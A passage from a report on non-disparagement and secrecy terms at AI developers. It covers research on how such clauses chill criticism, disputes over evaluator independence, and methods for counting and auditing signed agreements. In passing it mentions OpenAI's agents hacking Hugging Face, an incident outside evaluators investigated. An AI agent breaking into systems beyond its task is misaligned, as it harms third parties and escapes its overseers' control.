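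In an industry with typical use of the agreements, the average rating fell by about 0.16 stars, or nearly 5%, and one-star reviews rose by 16%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more on the drawbacks of their jobs and no more on the advantages. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22%, though from under 2% of reviews. Reviewers also became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests that they were less afraid of retaliation. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that the economists' revised version, published in 2026, puts the fall in ratings at about 6%, concentrated among employers that already had low ratings.

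Other research makes it unlikely that workplaces in the three states simply got worse. deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found, in an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, that safety and other working conditions improved after states limited non-disclosure agreements. Workers also complained more to the authorities. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found a significant increase in federal safety inspections that began with a whistleblower.

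News coverage is a closer parallel to public criticism of an AI company. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) followed 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021. After the same three laws, companies with headquarters in those states received about 0.24 more articles per quarter than expected from the comparison with other companies, a rise of roughly 6% on the average of 3.9. The extra articles were mostly negative, on subjects such as lawsuits and crime. Financial news, which the laws did not affect, stayed the same. Journalists also cited employees as sources more often.

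The increase came from companies with many employees. Holstead and colleagues suggest that large companies find it harder to work out who spoke to a journalist, so their staff have less to fear. If they are right, removing a legal restriction helps least where the employer can easily identify the critic. Someone who leaves a ten-person safety team and writes about that team's work has almost no anonymity.

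None of this research separates the effects of non-disparagement terms from those of confidentiality terms. The laws also freed people to talk only about unlawful conduct, whereas many criticisms of AI developers concern lawful decisions. Reviewers also gave lower marks for career opportunities and senior management, which suggests that the effect may have spread further. They may have felt freer to criticise in general, or people who had been harassed may have marked their employers down on everything. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the effects on ratings and on hiding details to news coverage of the agreements.

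### Terms that a court would not enforce

California mostly refuses to enforce non-compete terms, but employers there still use them. This lets economists test whether a term changes behaviour even when courts won't enforce it.

*Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018) uses a 2014 survey of 11,505 American workers. About 40% of the employees asked said a non-compete had been a factor in turning down an offer from a competitor. Workers' views on whether their non-compete was a barrier were unrelated to whether their state enforced non-competes. Their beliefs about being sued mattered much more, and so did their employer's behaviour. A reminder from the employer about the non-compete was associated with a 39-percentage-point increase in the likelihood of refusing an offer. Employers may mainly remind the people they expect to leave, so the reminders may not have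 caused all of that increase.

In the same survey, 67.4% of people who had ever signed a non-compete said it had never influenced a decision to stay or leave. Many of them may never have wanted to join a competitor. Similarly, many people who sign non-disparagement terms may have no serious criticism to make, and the terms matter only for those who do.

In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), the same three economists reported that workers with non-competes changed jobs less often, and tended to avoid competitors when they did, whether or not their state enforced the terms. A likely reason is that people don't know the law. In later work by two of the economists, as reported by the law-review site Jotwell, about 75% of employees in states that enforce non-competes believed that the terms were enforceable, and so did about 70% in states that don't.

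Correcting employees' mistaken beliefs about whether a term is enforceable helps only partly. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) told employees whether their own non-competes were enforceable. This changed what the employees believed and what they expected to do, but an unenforceable non-compete still seemed to affect their decisions about taking a new job.

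Surveys can't fully rule out that people who sign non-competes differ from people who don't. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr avoided this problem with an experiment. Two finance firms made about 14,000 offers of short-term work to freelance recruiters, and the researchers randomly chose which offers included a non-compete. Removing it increased movement between the competing firms by 36% to 52%. Many workers seemed unaware of the non-compete until the firm contacted them after the job had ended. All the contracts kept a confidentiality term, and the researchers found no evidence that removing the non-compete led to leaks.

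### From job moves to criticism

Non-disparagement terms could deter people more than non-competes do. A worker who breaks a non-compete usually gets a better job, while someone who criticises her former employer rarely gains anything for herself, so even a small risk may be enough to stop her. A study of assault and harassment survivors by Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) found that secrecy obligations could leave people isolated, struggling to find jobs and afraid that the other side would enforce the agreement.

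The terms may also have a weaker effect than expected, because a company that sues a critic draws attention to the criticism. The head of research at METR, who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement, thought that suing anyone over reasonable criticism about safety would be totally against OpenAI's interests. But the agreement also threatened vested equity, and OpenAI might have been able to act on that threat without going to court first.

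In the experiment, the non-compete cut job moves by about 30%. If non-disparagement terms cut criticism by the same proportion, the silence of the 20 people who left Larkfield under such terms would lower the outsider's estimate to about 10%, not far above the 6% it would reach if they were free to speak.

The findings on void terms apply more directly here, because they concern how people understand contracts in general. They support the Google DeepMind employee's suspicion that the company's clause existed to intimidate people. They also suggest that a legislature can't free people to speak just by making the terms void, and that sending each person a letter of release would probably help more.

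The findings on reminders suggest that disclosure could itself discourage people from speaking. Someone who has forgotten her non-disparagement term may speak freely until her former employer publicises it. An organisation that publishes its terms should therefore tell signatories what they are still free to say, or release them from the terms at the same time.

### What former AI staff report

Former staff of AI companies describe very different experiences. Nanda came to think that he had undervalued his freedom to speak, and one early OpenAI employee kept quiet about his old agreement until the company let him mention it. Kirsch and Liguori, however, criticised Google even though its lifetime clause applied to them. Both had just resigned, so they were probably much more willing than most to take the risk.

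In the LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's agreements, METR's head of research recalled that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that the company could take back her equity. But she thought signing had probably had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

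Hilton thought that the main effect of OpenAI's contract depended on how constrained each person felt, which outsiders had little way of knowing. Some might have felt very constrained, while others might have missed the clause when they signed. The accounts above can't settle this, because they come from people willing to discuss their contracts in public, and the people whom a term silenced most completely are the least likely to do that.

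OpenAI's release of its former staff from the terms in May 2024 provides a rough test. If the terms had held back a lot of criticism, some of it should have come out afterwards. Hilton signed *A Right to Warn* less than two weeks after the company announced the release. But Piper reported that the overwhelming majority of those who received the company's message made no immediate public comment. Hilton said that some legal uncertainty remained, that the company could still retaliate in other ways, and that some people were taking their time over what to say. He also said that most didn't want to be publicly associated with a controversy, and that most weren't inclined to disparage their former employer anyway. A few weeks of silence is also weak evidence of what someone would do years later if they learned that the company had done something dangerous.

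### Other reasons to keep quiet

The head of research at METR didn't think AI companies should have non-disparagement terms. She agreed that many researchers and staff at these companies, including herself, had felt unable to share honest criticism with anyone beyond a few people they trusted, but she thought this was mainly due to other pressures.

She named confidentiality agreements first and the informal power of the companies second. A company can become less keen to collaborate on research with a critic, or apply its confidentiality policies more strictly to that person. It can also make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there, or even dismiss them. Finally, many researchers want others to see them as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

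Fear of losing money can add to the informal pressure. Another commenter thought former OpenAI staff could reasonably fear that the company would cost them a lot of money if they did something it really disliked, even if it didn't breach the non-disparagement term. OpenAI's power to stop people from selling their units made that fear plausible, and deleting the term would not by itself remove it.

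The signatures on *A Right to Warn* support this explanation. The four current OpenAI employees who signed anonymously had not yet signed the exit papers that contained the non-disparagement term, so they presumably hid their names for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs.

These pressures probably explain most of current staff's silence. They explain less about someone who has left the industry, doesn't need its cooperation and wants to criticise a company using public facts. Confidentiality doesn't stop her, and she may not mind looking partisan, so a non-disparagement term could be the main thing holding her back. For others, the informal pressure is a reason to comply with the term. The METR researcher kept her promise partly because she wanted companies to keep trusting her.

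### Two disputes in October 2026

In October 2026 Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, accused the company of punishing them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, two of them had helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had examined the incident from outside, and Korbak was their technical contact at OpenAI.

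Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of the way he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. Balesni said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said the company dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

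OpenAI denied retaliating. It said all three had more than once broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI wrote in an internal memo, which it shared with reporters, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The company also said it agreed with their recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

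The public record doesn't show which account is right. The researchers warned that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues, which could be true in either case. If OpenAI punished them for working closely with evaluators, its remaining staff have good reason to avoid such work. If it dismissed them for real breaches, staff who don't know exactly what those were may still avoid legitimate conversations with evaluators to be safe. The three had little trouble criticising OpenAI after they left, so the question is whether current staff will speak. OpenAI's explanation for the dismissals cites its rules about information and doesn't mention non-disparagement.

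The other dispute concerned outside evaluators, whose reports are supposed to make the public rely less on employees speaking up. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals.

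Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed this description. Anthropic said it did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, however, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text. It normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. One source told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

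A contract that Reuters saw could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The evaluator might then be free to call a model dangerous but unable to publish the evidence. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate aim, but the facts a company most wants to protect may be the ones readers need to judge how dangerous a model is.

Informal pressure affected METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the two organisations revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after its feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is the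 hope of future cooperation that METR's head of research had described two years earlier.

### What a declaration limited to these terms would miss

Suppose Larkfield truthfully declares that it has no non-disparagement terms and has released everyone who ever signed one. It could still dismiss an engineer for discussing a failed test with an evaluator, if its confidentiality policy counts this as a leak. It could also stop a critic from selling her shares or require an evaluator to submit a report for approval. The declaration would still be true, but readers might wrongly conclude that people who know about Larkfield's models can speak freely about them.

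Larkfield could disclose most of these restrictions by stating whether its confidentiality terms have a safety exception, which outside organisations its staff may talk to, and when it can prevent former staff from selling their shares. It could also publish the parts of its evaluation contracts that deal with redaction and approval. This information would matter more to current staff and evaluators than disclosures about non-disparagement terms, which mainly concern people who have left.

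The wish to stay on good terms with a developer isn't in any contract, so Larkfield could not disclose it. Only the people who feel that pressure can report it, as METR and Redwood did.

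## How common the terms are and why that is hard to measure

To apply the Larkfield calculation to a real company, an outsider needs to know how many of its former employees signed non-disparagement terms. No representative figure appears to exist for AI developers or AI safety non-profits. Even for American workers in general, economists have mostly counted other restrictions.

### What surveys have counted

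The best figures are for non-compete terms. *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2021) analyses the 2014 online survey of 11,505 Americans mentioned earlier. The survey began with an explanation of what a non-compete is and how it differs from a non-disclosure agreement, because people often confuse the two. Respondents then reported whether they had heard of non-competes, had ever agreed to one, and were currently bound by one.

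About 15% of respondents said they were bound by a non-compete and 55% said they were not. The other 30% gave no clear answer, usually because they had never heard of non-competes. So the true share among respondents could be anywhere from 15% to 45%. The economists used what they knew about the uncertain respondents to predict which of them had a non-compete, and estimated that about 18% of the American labour force was bound by one. About 38% had agreed to one at some point.

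Non-competes are most common among the kinds of people AI developers employ. The rate was 35% in computer and mathematical jobs. The economists' model predicted a rate of 44% for salaried graduates earning $100,000 at for-profit companies, with access to trade secrets. Non-profits used non-competes about half as often as for-profit employers (9.8% against 19%). That gap may not hold for non-disparagement terms, because a non-profit that depends on donations has as much reason as a company to protect its reputation, even though it may have few trade secrets.

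*Bundling Postemployment Restrictive Covenants* (Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi, 2021) used a 2017 survey of 33,637 visitors to Payscale, a salary comparison website. After weighting the answers to match the American workforce, it found that 57% of workers had definitely or probably signed a non-disclosure agreement, including 73% of those in computer and mathematical jobs. Employers tend to use such restrictions together, and 18% of workers had a non-disclosure agreement, a non-compete, and bans on recruiting former colleagues and soliciting former clients. The paper mentions non-disparagement agreements as a similar restriction, but the survey didn't cover them.

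Estimates of how common non-disparagement terms are rest mainly on impressions. Spurling told Fortune that she had never seen a release agreement without one, and Quirk guessed about 75% for larger Y Combinator companies. Both were talking about severance paperwork, so their remarks don't show what share of all leavers sign such terms, since many people resign and receive no severance.

Business Insider has reviewed 36 non-disclosure agreements from the technology industry. These show what companies write in their contracts, but they are the agreements reporters managed to obtain, not a random sample, so the share containing a particular clause could be far from the share across the industry. Can't Buy My Silence's *Speak Out Survey* has a similar weakness. The campaign, which wants to change the law on non-disclosure agreements, invites people to fill in an anonymous questionnaire about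 the agreements and about bullying and harassment. People who have had a bad experience are more likely to find and finish it.

### Why the terms are hard to count

The most obvious obstacle is the secrecy provision, which forbids people who signed from saying so. In the 2014 survey, only 0.23% of respondents preferred not to say whether they had a non-compete. A survey about secret non-disparagement terms would probably get many more refusals, disproportionately from people who had signed. Starr and colleagues could estimate the answers of respondents who were unsure from those of similar people who did answer. That method fails if people who refuse have the same jobs and salaries as people who answer, but refuse because they signed.

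People also forget what they signed, or never knew. Among people who had ever agreed to a non-compete, 8.8% said they had signed at least one without knowing it and found out later, a figure that excludes anyone who still hasn't found out. Nearly 7% of people given a non-compete signed it without reading it.

Employers' answers suggest that workers under-report non-competes. Colvin and Shierholz surveyed American workplaces in 2017 for the Economic Policy Institute, a research organisation. About 32% of workplaces said that all their employees had to sign a non-compete, and 49% said that at least some did. From this they calculated that non-competes covered between 27.8% and 46.5% of private-sector workers. The range is wide because "some" could mean one employee or nearly all of them, but even the low end is well above the 18% from the survey of workers. Differences in samples and dates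 may explain part of the gap. The Institute also points out that employers may put a non-compete in a long staff handbook, or present it among many other forms on the first day of work.

Survey results on non-disparagement terms also depend on whether people are asked before or after they leave. OpenAI's term was in its exit papers, so a survey of its staff in early 2024 would have found almost nobody who had signed one. Only former employees could have reported it, and they are harder to reach because they work for other organisations and some have left the industry.

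Even with a good list of former employees, the share who signed a non-disparagement term depends on which of them are counted. Suppose 300 people have left Larkfield, including 40 it dismissed. Of those 40, 30 signed a term in return for severance, and no other leavers signed one. Larkfield could accurately say that 10% of its leavers signed, and a critic could accurately say that 75% of the people it dismissed did. To calculate these figures, an outsider would need to know how many people left and why. Companies rarely publish this, so outsiders have to piece together a list from public profiles and old staff pages.

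A single percentage for a company can also hide large differences among its staff. At Anthropic the use of the terms varied by country, and at Google their length depends on when a person joined. Piper thought OpenAI had probably not imposed the terms uniformly in some periods, partly because it had never offered them to Geoffrey Irving, now research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute. Seniority may also matter. In the Payscale data, chief executives were about nine percentage points more likely than ordinary staff to have all four restrictions studied. A survey that mostly reached junior engineers in San Francisco could miss the people whose silence matters most.

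Finally, respondents may interpret the same question differently. The Signals Network's *Tech Whistleblowing Essentials*, a legal guide for technology workers, quotes the journalist Matt Drange as saying that NDAs now "come in two flavors", non-disclosure and non-disparagement. Someone who answers yes to "Did you sign an NDA?" could have signed either or both. Asking about "disparagement" is not much clearer. METR's head of research signed OpenAI's term but assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. If she had been asked in a survey whether she had promised not to make true criticisms of OpenAI, she might sincerely have said no. Quoting two or three typical clauses and asking whether the respondent had signed anything similar would be safer.

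### The count of former OpenAI staff

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* seems to be the only published attempt to count signers at an AI developer. It borrowed its method from internet and telephone companies. American intelligence agencies can require such a company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to reveal the demand. Some companies therefore stated on their websites that they had never received such a demand. If one arrived, the company could delete the statement, and attentive readers would infer that it had received one. Such a statement is called a warrant canary, after the birds miners once used to detect poisonous gas.

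The post compiled an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff, partly from data supplied by AI Watch, which tracks people working in the field, and invited those who were free of the terms to comment or email. The figures given earlier, of more than 500 possible signers and five reported releases, come from the list after its first corrections. A footnote gives the total who had reported being free of the terms as seven and names four who had never signed, including Kokotajlo. Five people released and four who never signed would make nine, so perhaps the post's editors updated one figure and not the other. On either figure, fewer than 2% of the people on the list had said they were free.

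The post also named people in influential jobs who might be bound. After the corrections, five remained: the head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the chief technology officer of its British counterpart, a policy adviser at the US standards agency NIST, the head of governance at the evaluation group Apollo Research, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The editors removed four others, including three who had never signed. They also replaced their original counts of former staff in policy and evaluation jobs with the phrase "a variety of".

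Of the nine people the post had named at various times, at least a third had never signed. This suggests that 500 was an overestimate of the number of signers, though nine prominent people are a poor guide to the rest. Some people on the list may have left before any of their equity vested, which would have given OpenAI less to threaten them with. One commenter who had never signed reported leaving that early. But the list was also missing some former staff, which would make the figure too low.

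Commenters questioned whether canaries would work for private contracts. The usual legal argument for warrant canaries is that the American government has much less power to make people speak, especially to make them lie, than to make them keep quiet. One commenter doubted that this limit applies to employers, who might be able to write contracts that oblige signers to deny having signed. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause. The same commenter thought the proposal would still work at OpenAI, because it was hard to imagine the company suing someone for failing to volunteer a lie. But they warned that future agreements could be written with canaries in mind.

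One person replied that the proposal, unlike a warrant canary, did not depend on people making statements in advance, only on enough free people speaking up for the silence of the rest to mean something. Piper thought that silence meant very little. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. Many others confirmed the same. The only people who had told her they were still bound had mutual terms, which the release did not cover, and she thought it reasonably likely that anyone else still bound would have contacted her anonymously.

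Piper's evidence is fairly strong against the possibility that OpenAI failed to release many of its former staff, but weak against the possibility that it failed to release a few. If OpenAI had failed to release a third of them, the chance that six people picked at random had all been released would be about 9%. If it had failed to release only one in twenty, the chance would be about 74%. Piper's six contacts were not a random sample, though she knew of nothing that would have led OpenAI to treat them differently. Her critic in the discussion was mainly worried about a small unreleased group. The critic accepted that most ordinary staff would not bother to make a statement, but was surprised that people in policy and evaluation jobs had not cleared the matter up, since a promise not to criticise OpenAI looked disqualifying in those jobs.

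They disagreed about how many people who are free to speak would do so if asked. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person is bound, and that nobody who is bound will comment. The person's silence raises that estimate to 51% if only 4% of free people would comment, and to 71% if 60% of free people in that person's position would. Piper's low response rate seems right for most of the 500. The higher rate is more plausible for the few in sensitive jobs, but the post had been up for only a short time when they argued about it. Some of those few may never have seen it, or may have needed their current employer's permission to answer.

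When they had no statement from a former employee, outsiders sometimes tried to infer from public criticism whether that person had signed non-disparagement terms. One commenter pointed out that Irving had criticised OpenAI on social media, so he was evidently willing to disparage it. Another objected that he might be saying only as much as he thought he could get away with. Irving then confirmed that he had never signed. The objection was still sensible, because Kirsch and Liguori criticised Google while its non-disparagement clause applied to them.

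### What 15 answers from 100 leavers can show

A proper survey would have the same problem with silence. Suppose 100 people have left an AI developer and a researcher writes to all of them. Fifteen answer, and three of those say that a non-disparagement term binds them. The obvious estimate is 3 out of 15, or 20%.

Without some assumption about the 85 people who didn't answer, the survey shows only that between 3% and 88% of the 100 are bound. The lower figure assumes that none of the 85 are bound, and the upper figure assumes that all of them are. The same reasoning gave a range of 15% to 45% in the non-compete survey, where the uncertain group was less than a third of the respondents.

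The 20% would be a reasonable estimate if bound and free people were equally likely to answer. They probably aren't, and the error could go in either direction:

| Chance that a free person answers | Chance that a bound person answers | Expected answers | True share bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 12 free, 3 bound | 20% |
| 30% | 5% | 12 free, 3 bound | 60% |
| About 13% | 30% | 12 free, 3 bound | 10% |

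In the middle row, most people bound by the terms don't reply because they fear breaching a secrecy clause. In the last row, people who resent having signed are more eager to reply than those with nothing to report. The researcher receives the same 15 answers in all three cases, so they can't tell which case is correct.

Reminders can narrow the range by bringing in more answers. If 80 of the 100 people had replied and 16 had said they were bound, the true share would be between 16% and 36%. But if people didn't reply because they had promised to stay silent, a second email is unlikely to get an answer. The researcher needs a way for them to answer without revealing what they signed.

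### Hiding each answer behind a coin toss

Survey researchers have a method for this called randomised response. Each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers yes, whatever the truth is. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully whether a non-disparagement term binds her. Nobody else can tell whether a particular yes is true.

The researcher can still estimate the total. Suppose 200 people take part and 120 of them, or 60%, say yes. About 100 should have tossed heads and said yes automatically. That leaves about 20 yeses from the 100 or so who tossed tails, which suggests that 20% of the whole group is bound. In general:

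true share = 2 × (share answering yes) − 1

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. Chance affects both who takes part and how the coins fall, and the formula doubles any error in the share answering yes. With 200 answers, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 6% and 34%. If the same 200 people had answered a direct question honestly, the margin would have been less than 6 points. The researcher would need about 1,200 people to match that using the coin.

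Few AI organisations have had that many people leave. For a safety non-profit with 20 former staff, the margin of error would be more than 40 percentage points. A researcher could pool answers from many organisations to estimate roughly how common the terms are across the field, but an applicant would learn almost nothing about one small institute.

The method also depends on people following the instructions. Someone who has signed a secret agreement may be reluctant to say yes even when the coin toss requires it. If ten of the 200 say no for this reason, the share answering yes falls from 60% to 55% and the estimate drops by half, to 10%. People too nervous to open the survey will still be missing from it.

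### Whether an answer could breach a secrecy provision

A person who tells a researcher outright that she signed OpenAI's non-disparagement term has broken the agreement's secrecy provision, even if the researcher promised her anonymity. That promise makes the company less likely to find out.

A randomised yes is harder to classify. About half of all participants would give that answer regardless, so it isn't a statement that the person signed anything, but it does carry some information. If 20% of the group is bound, a person who says yes has a one in three chance of being bound, while a person who follows the rules and says no is certainly not bound. OpenAI's agreement forbade disclosing its terms to anyone "directly or indirectly", and a cautious lawyer might worry that "indirectly" covers a randomised yes. A company would have trouble proving a breach because it would have to show how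 the coin fell, though in a lawsuit it might be able to question the signer about that under oath.

Researchers could instead ask people about others' agreements. Starr and colleagues asked respondents to estimate how common non-competes were in their occupation and industry, reasoning that workers know more about their field than their own contracts show. A former employee of an AI developer could similarly estimate how many of those who left had signed a non-disparagement term. She would reveal less about herself, but she might base her estimate mostly on her own agreement. If several people repeated the same rumour, their answers could also be mistaken for independent evidence.

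Someone who is unsure whether she may answer a survey can ask a lawyer first. The Signals Network advises technology workers that talking to a lawyer about private company matters never breaches a non-disclosure agreement. But few people would go to that trouble for a survey. The employer could make it unnecessary by telling all signatories in writing that they may answer.

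## How a public declaration could be checked

Suppose Larkfield AI says on its website that it does not use non-disparagement terms. Outsiders cannot see the company's contracts to check this claim, and the people who could correct it may have promised not to mention the terms.

Apple once made a similar statement to the SEC. In September 2021 the investor Nia Impact Capital asked Apple's board for a public report on clauses that conceal harassment, discrimination and other unlawful acts. *US SEC allows Apple shareholder's push for details on non-disclosure* (Love and Nellis) reports that Apple wanted to keep the proposal off the ballot because "the company's policy is to not use such clauses". Two former employees, Cher Scarlett and Ashley Gjovik, complained to the SEC that Apple had made false statements. AppleInsider's *Whistleblower casts doubt on Apple's claims that it doesn't silence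 employees* reports that Scarlett enclosed a copy of a settlement agreement.

The SEC refused Apple's request because the company had not "substantially implemented the proposal", and did not decide whether the statement was false. In *State Treasurer Support for Transparency in Employment Agreements* (2022), a group of state treasurers then asked the SEC to investigate the statement. The proposal won 50.04% of the vote, according to Governance Intelligence's *Apple shareholders back social proposals*. Late in 2022, Apple published the report that acknowledged non-disparagement terms in some separation agreements.

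Apple's two statements may both be true, because the proposal concerned only clauses that limit discussion of unlawful acts. But someone who read only the first could easily have concluded that Apple had no non-disparagement terms. A fuller answer came only after a former employee's document, a shareholder vote and a legal review.

### Publishing the templates

The easiest way to let people check a declaration is to publish the standard forms. Larkfield's legal department would collect them, remove any names and sums, and post them with dates, which might take a few days. Readers could then spot a term that the company doesn't regard as non-disparagement, such as a ban on statements that "could harm the reputation of the Company". Former staff could compare the published form with the one they signed.

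Anyone checking a declaration would need to see every form of agreement the organisation uses. D. E. Shaw, a New York investment firm, added an exception for whistleblowers to its employment agreements in April 2019 but not to its separation agreements until June 2023, according to Goodwin's *Employers Encouraged to Revisit Whistleblower Protection* (2023). By then the SEC was already investigating, as Berkowitz (2023) notes. Someone who read only the employment agreement during those four years would have thought the problem was solved. Meanwhile, to collect deferred pay, departing staff had to state that they had filed no complaints with any government agency, according to the SEC (2023).

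Some restrictions appear outside employment contracts and exit papers. The SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) concerns a confidentiality statement that the company used in internal investigations. Witnesses who signed it could lose their jobs for discussing their interviews without the legal department's permission. Company policy didn't require the form, but it was enclosed in a manual, and investigators had witnesses sign it at the start of an interview. A personnel department asked for "our employment templates" could overlook such a form in good faith.

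Templates also reveal nothing about individually negotiated agreements, so a complete and accurate set could accompany a false declaration.

### Letting signers contradict the company

Larkfield could publish a binding release from all its secrecy provisions, so that anyone with an agreement that contradicts its declaration would be free to disclose it. Lawyers would draft the release once, and former staff would do the checking unpaid.

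The release has to look reliable to someone who fears a lawsuit. McCandlish announced Anthropic's waiver from a new, unverified forum account, and a reader had to point out that another co-founder, Jack Clark, had confirmed it on Twitter. A signed and dated document on the company's website would be better. Some agreements, like OpenAI's, can be changed only in a document that both parties sign, so Larkfield could post a signed form for former employees to countersign.

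Waiving secrecy alone may not be enough. If a former employee writes, "Larkfield's declaration is false, because I signed one of these terms in 2023," she has harmed Larkfield's reputation and may have breached the non-disparagement term, even though the secrecy provision no longer binds her. The release should expressly let signers contradict the declaration and publish the terms they signed.

This method can expose an agreement that the company has hidden or lost, but only if someone speaks. If each person who signed independently has a 5% chance of coming forward, the chance that at least one does is 79% with 30 signatories and 14% with three. Silence after a release is therefore weak evidence that a small organisation has no undisclosed agreements, and not very strong evidence for a large one.

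Some people would show their agreement to one person they trust but not to the public. A law firm, newspaper or non-profit could collect copies in confidence, check that they were genuine by comparing them with each other and with the emails that came with them, and ask the company to respond. It could then announce that it held agreements contradicting the declaration, without naming anyone.

Similarly, in the Apple dispute, an investor could raise the contradiction before Scarlett was ready to do so in public. Nia Impact Capital told the SEC that it had "received information, confidentially provided" about Apple's clauses, and Scarlett later identified herself as the source, AppleInsider reports.

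A channel can reveal side letters (short separate agreements that add to or change the main one) that are missing from the company's files. It can't help people who kept no copy. Without a release from Larkfield, sending an agreement to a non-profit could breach the secrecy provision, since the SEC rule protects only communication with the SEC. If only one person has left a small institute recently, the institute will guess who sent the copy. The public would have to trust whoever ran the channel, so funding from the AI developers would be a problem. One channel could serve the whole field, which would spread the cost, but it would need to operate for years because people may leave long before they decide to come forward.

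### Reading the signed agreements

An outside lawyer or auditor can read the agreements people signed. Britain's National Audit Office did this for its report *Confidentiality clauses and special severance payments* (2013). It asked four government departments for 72 exit agreements and received 44. In five cases the departments confirmed that no agreement existed. It found six more agreements in the Treasury's files. Of the 50 it read, 23 prohibited derogatory or disparaging statements about the employer, and 49 required secrecy about the agreement's existence and terms.

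The departments could not tell the auditors how many agreements they had signed. Departments were supposed to get the Treasury's approval for special severance payments, so the National Audit Office compiled a list of approvals and asked for the agreements behind them. But that list was missing five cases that appeared on the education department's own list. The auditors had these difficulties even though they had a statutory right to see the documents. A firm that Larkfield hires would see only what Larkfield agrees to show it.

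Larkfield should therefore give its auditor access to payroll and payment records as well as a folder of contracts. The auditor could identify everyone who left and every payment beyond final wages, then ask for the paperwork for each departure and payment.

Independence and detail also matter. Apple's report doesn't name the lawyers Apple hired or state how many signed agreements they read, if any. It reports "limited instances" of restrictive wording but doesn't give a number. Its 96% figure is a share of staff, but readers could mistake it for the share of agreements that the lawyers checked.

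### How many agreements an auditor has to read

Reading everything may be expensive at a large company, so an auditor might take a random sample. If a share *p* of a large set of agreements contains the term, the chance that one randomly chosen agreement lacks it is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* of them all lack it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

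If 5% of the agreements contain the term, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If 1% contain it, the auditor needs a sample of 299 for the same chance. When the set is small, or only one agreement contains the term, the auditor has to read nearly all the agreements.

| Agreements on the list | How many contain the term | Number to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
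|---|---|---|
| Very many | 5% | 59 |
| Very many | 1% | 299 |
| 1,000 | One | 950 |
| 20 | One | 19 |

One agreement with the term is enough to disprove Larkfield's declaration. Finding none in 59 agreements suggests only that the term probably appears in fewer than 5% of all the agreements, so at a company with 2,000 agreements it could still bind almost 100 people.

The formula also works only if every agreement could end up in the sample. Suppose Larkfield has 1,000 agreements, and the 50 that contain the term (5%) are all side letters or settlements that its general counsel keeps in a separate folder. If the auditor draws from the personnel department's list, which contains only the other 950, the auditor won't find the term in a sample of 59, or even by reading all 950.

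Agreements with the term also tend to cluster. In the British audit, 10 of the 12 health agreements banned derogatory statements, compared with one of the nine from the local government department. In the earlier example, 300 people had left Larkfield, and 30 of the 40 it dismissed had signed agreements with the term. Ten files drawn at random from all 300 would have about a 66% chance of including at least one with the term, while ten drawn from the 40 dismissals would almost certainly include one. An auditor should therefore read every agreement that came with a payment and sample the rest.

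A small non-profit should have a lawyer read every agreement. If it has 20 and one contains a non-disparagement term, a lawyer who reads ten at random has a 50% chance of finding it. At a quarter of an hour each, reading all 20 would take about five hours, whereas reading 1,000 would take 250. The lawyer can publish whether any agreement contained the term without saying how many did, which matters when colleagues could use the number to work out who signed.

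Software can search large files quickly, but a search for "disparage" would miss Larkfield's own clause, which doesn't contain the word.

### An officer's signature

A senior officer could sign the declaration and accept legal liability if it is false. This would give the officer a strong reason to find out what the company's lawyers have been sending to departing staff, and to refuse to sign if the declaration is false, though the signature alone would not uncover anything. The direct cost is small, but a careful officer will want someone to search the files first.

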